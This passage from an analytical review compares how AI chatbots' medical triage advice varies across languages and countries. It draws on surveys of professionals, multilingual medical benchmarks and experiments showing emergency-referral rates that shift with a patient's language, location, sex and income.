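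Supporters of adaptation can reply that when a message doesn't name the country, its language may be the only clue. A model that ignores the language still has to base its advice on some country, and that may well be the US. Some languages also indicate the country much more reliably than Spanish does. Nearly all Japanese speakers live in Japan, and in the chest-pain case most of the answers gave Japan's emergency number, probably because the question was in Japanese.

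This reply is convincing for phone numbers, where a sensible guess is better than defaulting to a foreign number. It is less convincing for anything the chatbot could find out by asking one question. In an emergency, the chatbot can give the urgent advice first and then say "call 119 if you are in Japan", which is safe even if the guess is wrong.

### When adaptation excuses bad advice

Bui and colleagues warn that people could misuse their work to justify harmful answers in the name of adaptation. Their concern is justified because a country's common medical practices can be bad ones. Raghunath and colleagues cite an Indian study in which 61% of outpatients received injections, though only 5–10% of cases called for one. A chatbot that adapted to this custom would recommend unnecessary injections and expose people to infections from reused needles.

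The depression case from Mumbai shows that a defence of local advice can go too far. The woman had given birth two weeks earlier, was crying every day, couldn't sleep and asked for medicine. Myna Bolo told her that this was normal and suggested talking to family, turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, with a doctor or therapist only if the feelings didn't go away. Dey and colleagues object to the rubric because it required the names of prescription drugs, and they are right that a chatbot shouldn't give those out. But the answer was still poor, because it didn't ask whether she had thought of harming herself or the baby, and it told her to wait before seeking professional help. This may well have been undertriage, and the Indian setting doesn't make the advice any safer.

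The best response is to adapt advice to a country's guidelines and resources rather than to its habits. Local experts can usually tell the difference. The Indian physicians who helped write the Bangalore cases knew which treatment followed the guidelines and which was only customary. Under this rule, advice would keep the Indian prices and the Japanese ambulance number but leave out the antibiotics for colds. The rule works less well where a country has no detailed guidelines, which Zeng and colleagues found was the case for parts of bowel cancer care in Italy and Romania. Somebody then has to decide which doctors to trust.

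### What 348 professionals thought

In 2026, Bui and colleagues asked doctors and other professionals what they would want, which researchers on both sides had mostly assumed they knew. The team surveyed 170 medical professionals, 121 people in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds language technology) and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the US. They recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and screened the Prolific recruits by profession.

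Survey respondents were told that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then chose which of two opinions was closer to their own. The first was that the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of language. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and healing, so the answer should follow the medical practices of the language's culture. Respondents could also write in another answer, which the team assigned to one of the two opinions where possible and otherwise excluded.

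The team also asked 11 openly available models the question, telling each to answer as a member of one of the professions working in one of the countries. The table shows the share choosing consistency, averaged across countries.

| Profession | People | Models playing that profession |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| NLP | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropology | 19.2% | 16.2% |

Anthropologists favoured adaptation by at least three to one in every country. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US. Of the six medical and NLP groups, only the German medical professionals had a statistically significant majority, and the gap between them and their US counterparts was also significant. Bui and colleagues conclude that neither profession has a strong preference, but NLP professionals probably do lean towards consistency. An average of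 61.2% chose it across the three NLP groups, which by a rough calculation is more than two standard errors above an even split.

Bui and colleagues suggest that American medical professionals are more aware of cultural differences. As evidence, they found that the US has the highest share of medical papers on cultural topics, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as in the survey. But with only three countries, two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

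The models were poor stand-ins for people. They exaggerated the support for consistency in medicine and NLP, and did not reproduce the difference between German and American medical professionals. Among the human medical professionals, Germans supported consistency most and Americans least, but prompts in English produced the most support for it and prompts in German the least. One model, Aya Expanse, gave different answers in different languages when it had no assigned profession, choosing adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

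The survey's main weakness is its forced choice. It had no good option for people who want advice to fit the patient's country but not change with the language, or for people who want the same content delivered differently. The second view was the most common in the optional comments, appearing in 13 of the 44 relevant ones. Eight comments objected that language and culture are different things, and seven warned of harmful bias.

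The sample also limits what we can conclude. All three countries are rich and Western, and Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger role. Of the 170 medical professionals, 32 listed school or vocational training as their highest qualification, so not all were doctors. The survey didn't include patients. Bui and colleagues also found no study testing whether consistent or adapted answers leave patients better off, which matters more than what any profession prefers.

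### Where the two sides could agree

Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider the five parts of a triage answer separately and assume the chatbot knows where the patient is.

| Part | Should the country change it? | Should the language alone change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Only if it changes which diseases are likely | No |
| Urgency | Only if it changes the risk or the time needed to reach care | No |
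| Destination | Yes, to whatever service provides that care there | No |
| Local details | Yes | No |
| Wording | Yes | Yes |

Urgency is the part of the advice most likely to be disputed. A patient four hours from the nearest hospital may need to set off when a patient next door to one could safely wait. Bui and colleagues describe workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals similarly said that roads, money and local logistics are closely linked to culture. A supporter of consistency can accept adjusting advice for these conditions, because the same adjustment would apply to an English speaker in the same village.

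The two sides still part on messages that don't reveal the country, on mild complaints where national guidelines really do differ, and on four questions that evidence could help to settle:

- How large are the differences between languages? If a model's Hindi and English advice differ no more than two runs in English do, the dispute has little practical importance for triage. If they often differ on whether to go to hospital, it is urgent.
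- Do the differences come from misunderstanding or from other norms? Both sides would call it an error if a model misread the Hindi word for numbness. If it understood the patient and applied Indian guidelines, supporters of adaptation might defend the answer. An experiment with headache cases in six languages tries to separate these two causes.
- Does a patient's way of speaking carry clinical information? A confused message may be a symptom, and people from different places may play pain up or down. If so, a model that ignored everything except the listed symptoms would discard useful evidence.
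- Does translating the message into English first remove the problem? It might stop the model from misreading a language it knows poorly. It could also introduce new mistakes and erase clues about where the patient lives, and the model might still give American advice, only now in fluent Hindi.

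## How much medical answers differ between languages

Researchers have compared medical answers across languages many times since 2023, but mostly with exam and general health questions rather than triage cases. Their results range from no measurable difference to scores in Zulu that are worse than guessing. Most of this variation comes from which models and languages they tested, but some comes from how they produced the test in each language.

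### Three ways to build a multilingual test

The cheapest way to compare a model's medical answers across languages is to translate an existing test, usually from English. Every language then has the same questions, so researchers can measure how consistently the model answers them. But a low score in Hindi could mean that the model is weak in Hindi, that the translation is bad, or both. The translated test also keeps the original country's answer key.

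Another way is to collect exams that already exist in each language. MMedBench does this with 53,566 questions in six languages. The wording is natural and the answers fit local medicine, but each language has different questions. If a model scores 85% in Spanish and 75% in Chinese, the Chinese exam may just be harder. Native exams can show whether a model knows enough to pass in Chinese, but not whether it would give Chinese and Spanish speakers the same answer to the same question.

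Clinicians can also write matching questions in several languages from the start, as Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did in *Multi-OphthaLingua*. According to Bui and colleagues, eye specialists wrote these questions in parallel in seven languages, each in their own native language, and tried to keep them neutral between regions. This gives natural wording and comparable content, but it takes a lot of specialists' time. Keeping the questions neutral also leaves out those whose right answer depends on the country.

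*CURE-Med* (2026) uses a cheaper form of parallel writing, in which GPT-4o composed each question separately in 13 languages from MedlinePlus, a US government health site, without translating. But a model that translates badly into Swahili may also write bad Swahili questions. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2025) combines two of the methods by using Polish medical exams, including some that professionals translated into English for foreign candidates.

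None of these methods separates good differences from bad ones. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that labels which questions should have the same answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, and which may have different answers, such as when to start screening. Even when they ask the same questions in each language, most researchers publish total scores for each language and not how often the answers agreed.

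### GPT-3.5 in four languages

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5, then a leading model, and MedAlpaca, a smaller medical model, on 2,070 English health questions of the kind the public asks and on machine translations of them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Its framework, XLingEval, measures correctness, consistency and verifiability.

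For correctness, GPT-3.5 itself compared each answer with an expert's reference answer and chose one of four labels. Adding up the three sets of questions gives these results for GPT-3.5:

| Compared with the expert's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
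| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert ten times as often in Hindi as in English. The Hindi and Chinese figures are less reliable than those for English and Spanish. Medical experts who checked a sample of the labels agreed with about 94% of them in English, 95% in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. The team could find only one expert for Hindi.

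For XLingEval, Jin and colleagues measured "consistency" by asking each question ten times in one language and comparing the ten answers with each other. This is closer to measuring random variation between runs than consistency across languages. For one set of questions, the answers scored nearly as high on similarity of meaning in Hindi (0.94) as in English (0.97), but the Hindi answers shared only about half as many word pairs as the English ones. The amount of random variation may therefore differ between languages, and an auditor who reruns only the English messages could mistake random variation in Hindi for an effect of the language.

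GPT-3.5 did only a little better than chance when checking medical answers in Hindi. Its verifiability score, which measures how well it tells a correct answer from a wrong or irrelevant one, was 0.92 in English, 0.87 in Spanish, 0.68 in Chinese and 0.62 in Hindi on the largest set of questions. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Which parts of an answer change

In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared four models' answers to 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into five parts and check whether each part agreed with the matching part of the English answer. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o labelled inconsistent, as a range across the three other languages and the two models in each group.

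| Part of the answer | ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4o | Llama 3 and Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 15–29% | 26–38% |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 31–46% | 52–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–53% | 65–78% |
| Individual caveats | 60–69% | 72–86% |
| Public health or professional advice | 43–55% | 66–83% |

The direct answer changed least and the caveats changed most. (The paper's text describes the caveats and the professional advice as mostly consistent, but its table shows the opposite.) The last row is the most relevant to triage because it includes advice to see a doctor. Taken at face value, it means this advice changed with the language about half the time, even with OpenAI's models.

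Answers counted as "inconsistent" include those that contradict each other, those that partly agree, and cases where one answer left out a part that the other included. English answers tended to give more detail, and Turkish ones often omitted whole parts. Some differences mattered. The English answer to one question called glacier milk powder unproven for hangovers, while the Turkish answer recommended it. Others were milder, such as 3–4 cups of coffee a day in English and 1–2 in Chinese.

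The study also has no baseline within English. If the team had reworded each English question and compared the two answers, the same strict judge would probably have found plenty of inconsistency. That judge, GPT-4o, agreed only moderately with human judges in German and somewhat more in Turkish and Chinese.

### HealMed

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful benchmark so far. It has the same 1,000 items in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Machines first translated the items, then two bilingual medical experts checked each one in turn. The work took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts.

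Of the items, 300 are multiple-choice exam questions and 300 are inference tasks, in which the model decides whether one medical statement follows from another. The other 400 are open questions, such as what causes asthma, which the model answers in its own words. None of the items is about how urgently a patient needs care.

The team tested 14 models on the first two types. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked highest and were the most stable. Their accuracy was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the three lower-resource languages (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the other six. The gap was often far larger among the other nine models, reaching 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

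Averaging over these three languages hides large differences between them. Models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese, roughly 6 points below English on average, but they scored 15.4 points below English in Swahili and 28.9 points below in Zulu. The next table shows the share of the 300 exam questions that seven of the models got right, calculated from the four sets of exams in *HealMed*.

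| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.3% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.3% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 33.0% |
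| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

Even the "stable" models do worse in some languages. Claude Sonnet 5 scored nearly 15 points lower in Zulu than in English. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 13 points higher than the ordinary version in English but 13 points lower in Zulu. Medical training in English may have made the model worse at Zulu, or at least worse at answering Zulu questions in the required format.

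Answer format probably explains some of the worst failures. On one set of 75 five-option questions, Qwen3-32B got only one right in Zulu, while random guessing would have got about 15. The model most likely failed to give a usable answer within the 32 tokens (word fragments) that the test allowed. That is still a failure for the user, but it isn't evidence that the model would choose different medical answers in Zulu.

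A model can also get the same score in two languages while answering individual questions differently. GPT-5.4 got 260 of the 300 exam questions right in both English and Swahili. Its scores on the four exams differed enough between the languages that at least 8 answers must have changed, and as many as 80 could have if the errors fell on different questions. *HealMed* ran each item only once, with some randomness switched on where the model allowed it, so it doesn't measure how much answers vary when the same question is repeated in the same language.

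GPT-5.5 graded ten models' answers to the open questions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the three lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The other eight models, all non-proprietary, did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, about 10% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu.

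Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, an older model, refused none of the 400 open questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused one in Portuguese, one in Japanese and none in the other seven languages.

### When the translation or the grader moves the score

*HealMed* tested models on both the unedited machine translations and the versions edited by experts. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average and changed only 4.8% of the words. Yet multiple-choice and inference scores differed between the two versions by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, in either direction. These differences are as large as most of the proprietary models' gaps between languages, so we may learn very little from a small gap on a purely machine-translated test.

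However, some of the movement is probably noise. The averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random changes add up instead of cancelling out. If chance alone switched one answer in ten between right and wrong from one run to the next, the score on a set of 75 questions would move by about 3 points on average, even with the same translation. The English control doesn't show how large this noise is, because the team reports it as an average in which increases and decreases cancel (+0.2 points). Repeated runs of both versions would show how much the editing mattered.

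The experts' edits also show that a more complete translation isn't always better. A Thai clinician explained that doctors in Thailand keep many technical terms in English because the Thai versions have no agreed form or are harder to recognise. Japanese doctors prefer Japanese terms but often write the names of tests such as CT and MRI in English. An evaluation that translates every term into Thai could therefore give a model questions that no Thai doctor would write.

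Automatic grading causes a similar problem. The team had medical experts score 45 answers in each of Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and compared their scores with GPT-5.5's. The average scores almost matched in Thai, but GPT-5.5 scored the Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than the expert did. Models' average scores were at most 0.27 points lower in Japanese than in English. GPT-5.5's harsher grading could explain that entire gap, although the experts didn't score any English answers for comparison.

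### Diagnosis in other languages

Some studies have found hardly any difference. The largest, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), used 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases. The researchers gave GPT-4o each patient's age, sex and symptoms in ten languages and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 19.9% of cases in English and 16.9–20.6% in the other nine languages, and in the top three in 27.0% of cases in English and 25.4–28.6% in the other languages. A medical model, Meditron3-70B, included the right disease in its first ten guesses less often in English than in any other language.

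The design removed much of what makes language difficult. The prompts described symptoms in a fixed template, using standard medical terms that experts had already translated, and the models had to reply in English. This tests whether a model can use medical knowledge when given clean Turkish terminology, but not whether it understands a Turkish patient. All ten languages are also well represented online, so the results don't show how well models handle Swahili or Zulu.

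The totals again don't show whether the model was right on the same cases in both languages. GPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis first in 978 cases in English and 978 in Turkish. If no case was in both groups, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only one language for 1,956 cases, or 40% of the total.

The languages did differ greatly in how often GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis, for example because it said it wasn't confident enough. This happened in 1 English case, no Spanish cases, 101 German cases, 108 Turkish cases and 247 Japanese cases. Chimirri and colleagues left these cases out of their percentages. For a patient, being told "I can't say" in Japanese is very different from getting a list of diseases in English, even if the lists in both languages would have been equally accurate.

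Results from full clinical cases are less uniform. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 vignettes based on real patients, in Polish and English. Professionals translated the vignettes back to check the translations. Two physicians scored the models' diagnoses, reasoning and proposed tests out of 24 points.

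GPT-5 averaged 19.23 in English and 19.25 in Polish. Bielik, a model made for Polish, also showed no clear gap, though it scored only about 11 in either language. The other four models did significantly better in English, by 2.8 to 6.7 points. Their weakness in Polish was mostly in the reasoning and the choice of tests, so scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed much of it.

This is also one of the few comparisons to include a triage decision, which was whether the patient needed to go into hospital. GPT-5 was right in 93.1% of English cases and 86.7% of Polish ones. With 30 vignettes, that probably means 27 out of 29 against 26 out of 30, a difference of one patient. Qwen2.5 fell from 93.3% in English to 76.7% in Polish, a difference of five patients, which still wasn't statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to show whether the triage was consistent.

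In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 vignettes in French and translated them into English, the reverse of the usual direction. Four of five models still did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points out of 18, so poor translation from English can't fully explain English's advantage. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, had no overall gap, but its median score was the full 18 points in both languages, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a small difference.

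A model's gap in one language does not reliably predict its gap in another. Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest gap in the Polish study, and its performance nearly collapsed in Zulu. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, which covers 121 rare diseases, Qwen2.5 was equally accurate in Chinese and English, while the American Llama 3.1 did better in English.

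### When English doesn't come first

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested GPT-4o, two Claude models and two Gemini models on XMedBench, the six-language test that accompanies the Apollo models. Scores varied substantially, and English did not consistently have the highest.

That result is weak evidence about consistency, because XMedBench takes its questions in four languages from separate native sources, and some of those exams may be easier than others. The paper's gaps between languages therefore aren't comparable with *HealMed*'s.

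Multiple-choice exams also make models look more capable than they are. *Reassessing High Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) made such questions harder to answer by guessing, and the best model's score fell 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish. The drops were similar, so in this case guessing inflated both scores but hid little of the difference between them.

Most of the models in these studies are out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now mainly of historical interest, and OpenAI has also replaced o3 and GPT-5. *HealMed* tested the most recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June 2026, but even that has successors. In the newer studies, the better general-purpose models usually have smaller gaps between languages, so the older averages probably overstate the problem for people who use the best current chatbots. They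 may still be a fair guide to small or specialised models that a clinic runs on its own computers.

### Triage studies in a single language

Much larger triage studies exist, but each uses only one language, so they can't measure consistency across languages. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki and compared each model's ESI levels with those the hospital's physicians had assigned. Agreement ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 in its instant mode to 0.47 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

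The patients were Greek, but the researchers turned their records into English vignettes before testing the models. The only Greek was the clinic's name, which the models had to write in capital letters. The study therefore doesn't show how well the models triage in Greek, or whether they would assign the same triage level in both languages.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used 1,057 recorded conversations between triage nurses and patients in Korean, without translating them. The patients were all at levels 3 to 5 of the Korean triage scale, because the hospitals didn't want to delay sicker people by asking for consent to record. The models had to pick out the urgent patients, those at level 3.

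With a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 73.8% correct, barely better than the 72.0% it would have got by calling every patient urgent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.0% by calling most patients urgent, so it correctly identified 90.9% of the urgent patients but only 23.3% of the non-urgent ones. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash got 26.9%, mostly because it called urgent patients non-urgent.

Comparing accuracy in the Korean and Greek studies doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the studies also differ in their patients, triage scales and model versions. The Greek study often supplied vital signs, while the Korean one supplied only conversation. Any of these differences might make a model do better in one study.

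The Korean recordings would be a good starting point for a real comparison between languages. Researchers could translate them into English, have bilingual clinicians check the translations, and run both versions several times to account for random variation in the answers. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tests one set of symptoms in six languages, but with far fewer cases.

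### What the gaps mean for the two positions

If Gemini 3 Flash can do almost as well on exam questions in Swahili as in English, Swahili speakers need not get worse answers, which is encouraging for supporters of consistency. Where scores do drop sharply, the causes look like plain errors, which supporters of adaptation don't want either. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.5 flagged problems with medical terminology in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones, but it flagged advice that didn't suit the patient's group in fewer than 3%.

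These tests can't show that adaptation is wrong, because most of them weren't designed to detect it. Many exam questions leave no room for national differences. For example, one item in *HealMed* asks which kind of muscle a motor nerve connects to, and the answer is the same in every country.

Free-form answers are the best place to look for adaptation to each country. Schlicht and colleagues found that the direct answers changed less between languages than the caveats and professional advice did. The simpler explanation is omission, especially in Turkish, where the models often left out the caveats and professional advice. But the pattern is also roughly what one would expect if the models agreed on the science and adjusted the practical details to each country. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the advice that changed was right for Turkey.

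Developers should test each language separately. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85–88% on the exam questions in English, Chinese and Swahili, but 73% in Zulu. A developer who tested only the first three languages might reasonably have stopped there and missed the lower score.

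## Whether the model misunderstands or applies another country's norms

A chatbot might tell an English speaker to go to hospital but tell a Hindi speaker with the same symptoms to book an appointment. It may have misread the Hindi, or it may have understood both messages but required more serious symptoms before sending someone in India to hospital. Only the second could be defended as adaptation to local norms, so we need to tell the two causes apart.

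### Ability and threshold

The same problem comes up with human doctors. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, studied how emergency physicians decide whether to transfer injured patients to a trauma centre. They used signal detection theory, which splits such decisions into two parts. Sensitivity is how well the doctor tells severe injuries from minor ones, and the threshold is how reluctant the doctor is to transfer anyone when unsure. If a doctor transfers a share *H* of severe cases and a share *F* of minor ones, their formulas amount to:

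- sensitivity = ln(*H*/(1 − *H*)) − ln(*F*/(1 − *F*))
- threshold = ln((1 − *F*)/*F*)

Here is how the two causes would look in a chatbot, with invented numbers:

| | Severe cases sent to hospital | Minor cases sent to hospital | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Hindi, misread | 50% | 20% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hindi, higher bar | 50% | 6% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

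The chatbot sends half of the severe cases to hospital in both Hindi rows, so only the minor cases reveal the cause. A test with a single case can't separate the causes this way. A model can also both misunderstand the patient and apply another country's norms. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* tested 168 emergency physicians and found that many had low sensitivity and most had a high threshold.

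If the model is misreading messages, the errors should be worst in languages it handles poorly, and they should make some cases look more urgent and others less, regardless of where the patient is. If it is applying another country's standard, its advice should change when the patient names a different country, even if the whole message is in English.

Misunderstanding is a problem in weaker models. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 crisis scenarios into 29 languages. Human raters judged the urgency about the same in every language, but models' labels for a single scenario sometimes ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". One example came from Llama 3.2, a small open model that officially supports only eight languages. It is hard to think of national norms that would produce this much variation.

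Misreading is subtler in larger models. Bazoge and colleagues had physicians score how well models extracted and interpreted the facts of a case. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.26 points lower (out of 5) in French than in English, while OpenAI's o3 showed no clear difference.

### One headache in six languages

Wong's six-language experiment, published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt in triage to separate misunderstanding from the use of another country's norms. The patient in the experiment is 38 and has had a two-week headache that painkillers don't help, with blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull, which a brain tumour can cause.

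Wong wrote the message by hand in each language and sent it 30 times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model released in May 2026. The model had to give a diagnosis, a severity score from 1 to 10 and one of three actions: emergency room (ER), doctor's appointment or self-care. The instructions were in English throughout, so every non-English test mixed two languages. No native speakers or medical professionals independently checked that the six versions were equivalent.

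Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence, in the language of the message, saying that the patient was in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Sent to ER, no location | Sent to ER, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
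| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

Without a location, the gap between 30% and 0% is too large to plausibly be chance, but 30 runs are too few to tell whether the Chinese or Spanish rate differs from either figure.

The ER rate for the English-speaking patient fell from 30% to 6.7% when the message placed them in Tokyo and to 0% when it placed them in Mumbai. In a final test, Gemini translated the Japanese message into English and triaged the translation, which raised the ER rate from 0% to 36.7%.

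### Does language stand in for location?

Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's medical habits. A Japanese message suggests Japan, where patients usually go to a clinic first, and an English one suggests the US, where doctors practise more defensively. On this account, the model understood the Japanese, since translation preserved the symptoms and the severity scores were nearly equal.

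The English results fit this account fairly well. Adding a US location barely changed the advice, as we'd expect if the model had already assumed one, and adding Mumbai clearly lowered the ER rate. The Tokyo result is weaker. Its confidence interval (1.8–21.3%) overlaps the one for English with no location (16.7–47.9%), though overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test on the two gives a *p*-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence given how many comparisons the study contains.

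The match between Arabic and English is harder to explain, because Wong describes supposed norms for Japan, the US and India but none for the Arabic-speaking world. Adding a US location tripled the ER rate, so the model probably wasn't already assuming that Arabic speakers were in the US.

Even when the message states a US location, the rates range from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese (last column of the table). This is the biggest difficulty for the idea that language matters only as a clue to location. If that were true, all six languages should give about the same rate once the location is stated. Instead, stating it made the advice less consistent, widening the spread between languages from 30 points to 57.

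Misreading alone doesn't explain the results either, because the English message went from 40% when the stated location was the US to 0% when it was Mumbai, with the same symptoms. Location and language both seem to affect the advice, and Wong's account covers only location.

The model may treat a Chinese speaker in the US as someone who would struggle to see a doctor. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found a similar pattern in English with the same headache. Gemini recommended the ER to 23% of patients who said they lived in one of the city's "nicer postcodes" and 73% of those who said they were uninsured. Wong suggests this is because the ER is the safe choice for someone who may not get a follow-up appointment. Nobody has tested whether this explains the Chinese result.

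### What the severity scores miss

Wong treats the nearly equal severity scores as evidence of equal comprehension, but two follow-up experiments suggest that these scores barely change, whatever the input. In the income experiment, Gemini's average severity score stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 while its rate of ER recommendations rose from 23% to 73%.

The other follow-up is more damaging because the diagnosis also changed. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, varied only the patient's age and sex. Gemini sent 33.3% of 38-year-old men to the ER and no 38-year-old women. It diagnosed all 30 of the women, but only 8 of the 30 men, with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull with no tumour or other known cause. The condition is most common in women of childbearing age, but it can permanently damage eyesight, so it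 is a poor reason to delay care. Average severity stayed between 7.3 and 8.0 across all ages and sexes, while ER rates ranged from 0% to 90%.

A change of diagnosis could therefore explain some of the language gap, even if the model inferred nothing about location. The language paper reports that the model's reasoning described the same clinical picture in every language, but not how often each diagnosis appeared. The grammar may also have revealed the patient's sex. In Hindi, the verb in "when I try to read" normally takes a different form for a man and a woman. If the Hindi message used the feminine form, that alone might have produced the 0%.

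In the translation test, Gemini could translate the Japanese symptoms into English, so a badly worded Japanese message is an unlikely cause. The test has a similar gap, though, because a model can translate a message well and still reason less well when it triages the original. Wong also didn't run this test for Hindi, the other language with no ER referrals.

A model's advice can vary within a single country. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a case from Indian maternal care in which a model understood a message equally well in two scripts but triaged it differently.

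### Other models and other topics

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-language experiment with another model or another illness. The sex and age experiment did include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, but only in English. Both recommended the ER for the 38-year-old in all 30 runs when the message didn't mention sex. Gemini did so in 16.7% of runs, compared with 30% in the language experiment, where the English message seems to have been nearly the same. If English had scored 16.7% in the language experiment, its lead over Hindi and Japanese would have been borderline. This headache seems to be close to Gemini's threshold for recommending the ER, so small changes can alter the advice, and clearer cases might show no language effect.

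Evidence that models infer a location from language is much stronger for other topics. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as how the public healthcare system is funded, without naming a country. With no added instructions, the American models described China's system in 42.9% of answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of answers to English ones. All seven models, including the three Chinese ones, leaned towards China when prompted in Chinese and towards the US when prompted in English.

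Many answers covered several countries or none in particular. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of English prompts got an American answer and 53.3% of Chinese prompts got a Chinese one. Wong's format also forced a single choice, which may have enlarged the effect, because an ordinary chatbot reply could say what to do in more than one country.

However, asking in a local language does not reliably produce a local answer. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the replies included the US answer, compared with the 26% expected if the models had no preference for it. The models usually gave the US answer alongside a correct local one, but in 6.5% of replies the US answer replaced the local one. A French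 speaker in Lyon might therefore get French advice, American advice or both.

### A Hindi speaker in San Francisco and one in Mumbai

Wong argues that inferring the country from the language suits people who live where their language is the usual one, and fails immigrants, expatriates and tourists. These are the ER rates for four such patients, using the US results for San Francisco:

| Patient | Doesn't mention location | Mentions location |
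|---|---|---|
| Hindi speaker in San Francisco | 0% | 73.3% |
| English speaker in San Francisco | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Hindi speaker in Mumbai | 0% | Not tested |
| English speaker in Mumbai | 30.0% | 0% |

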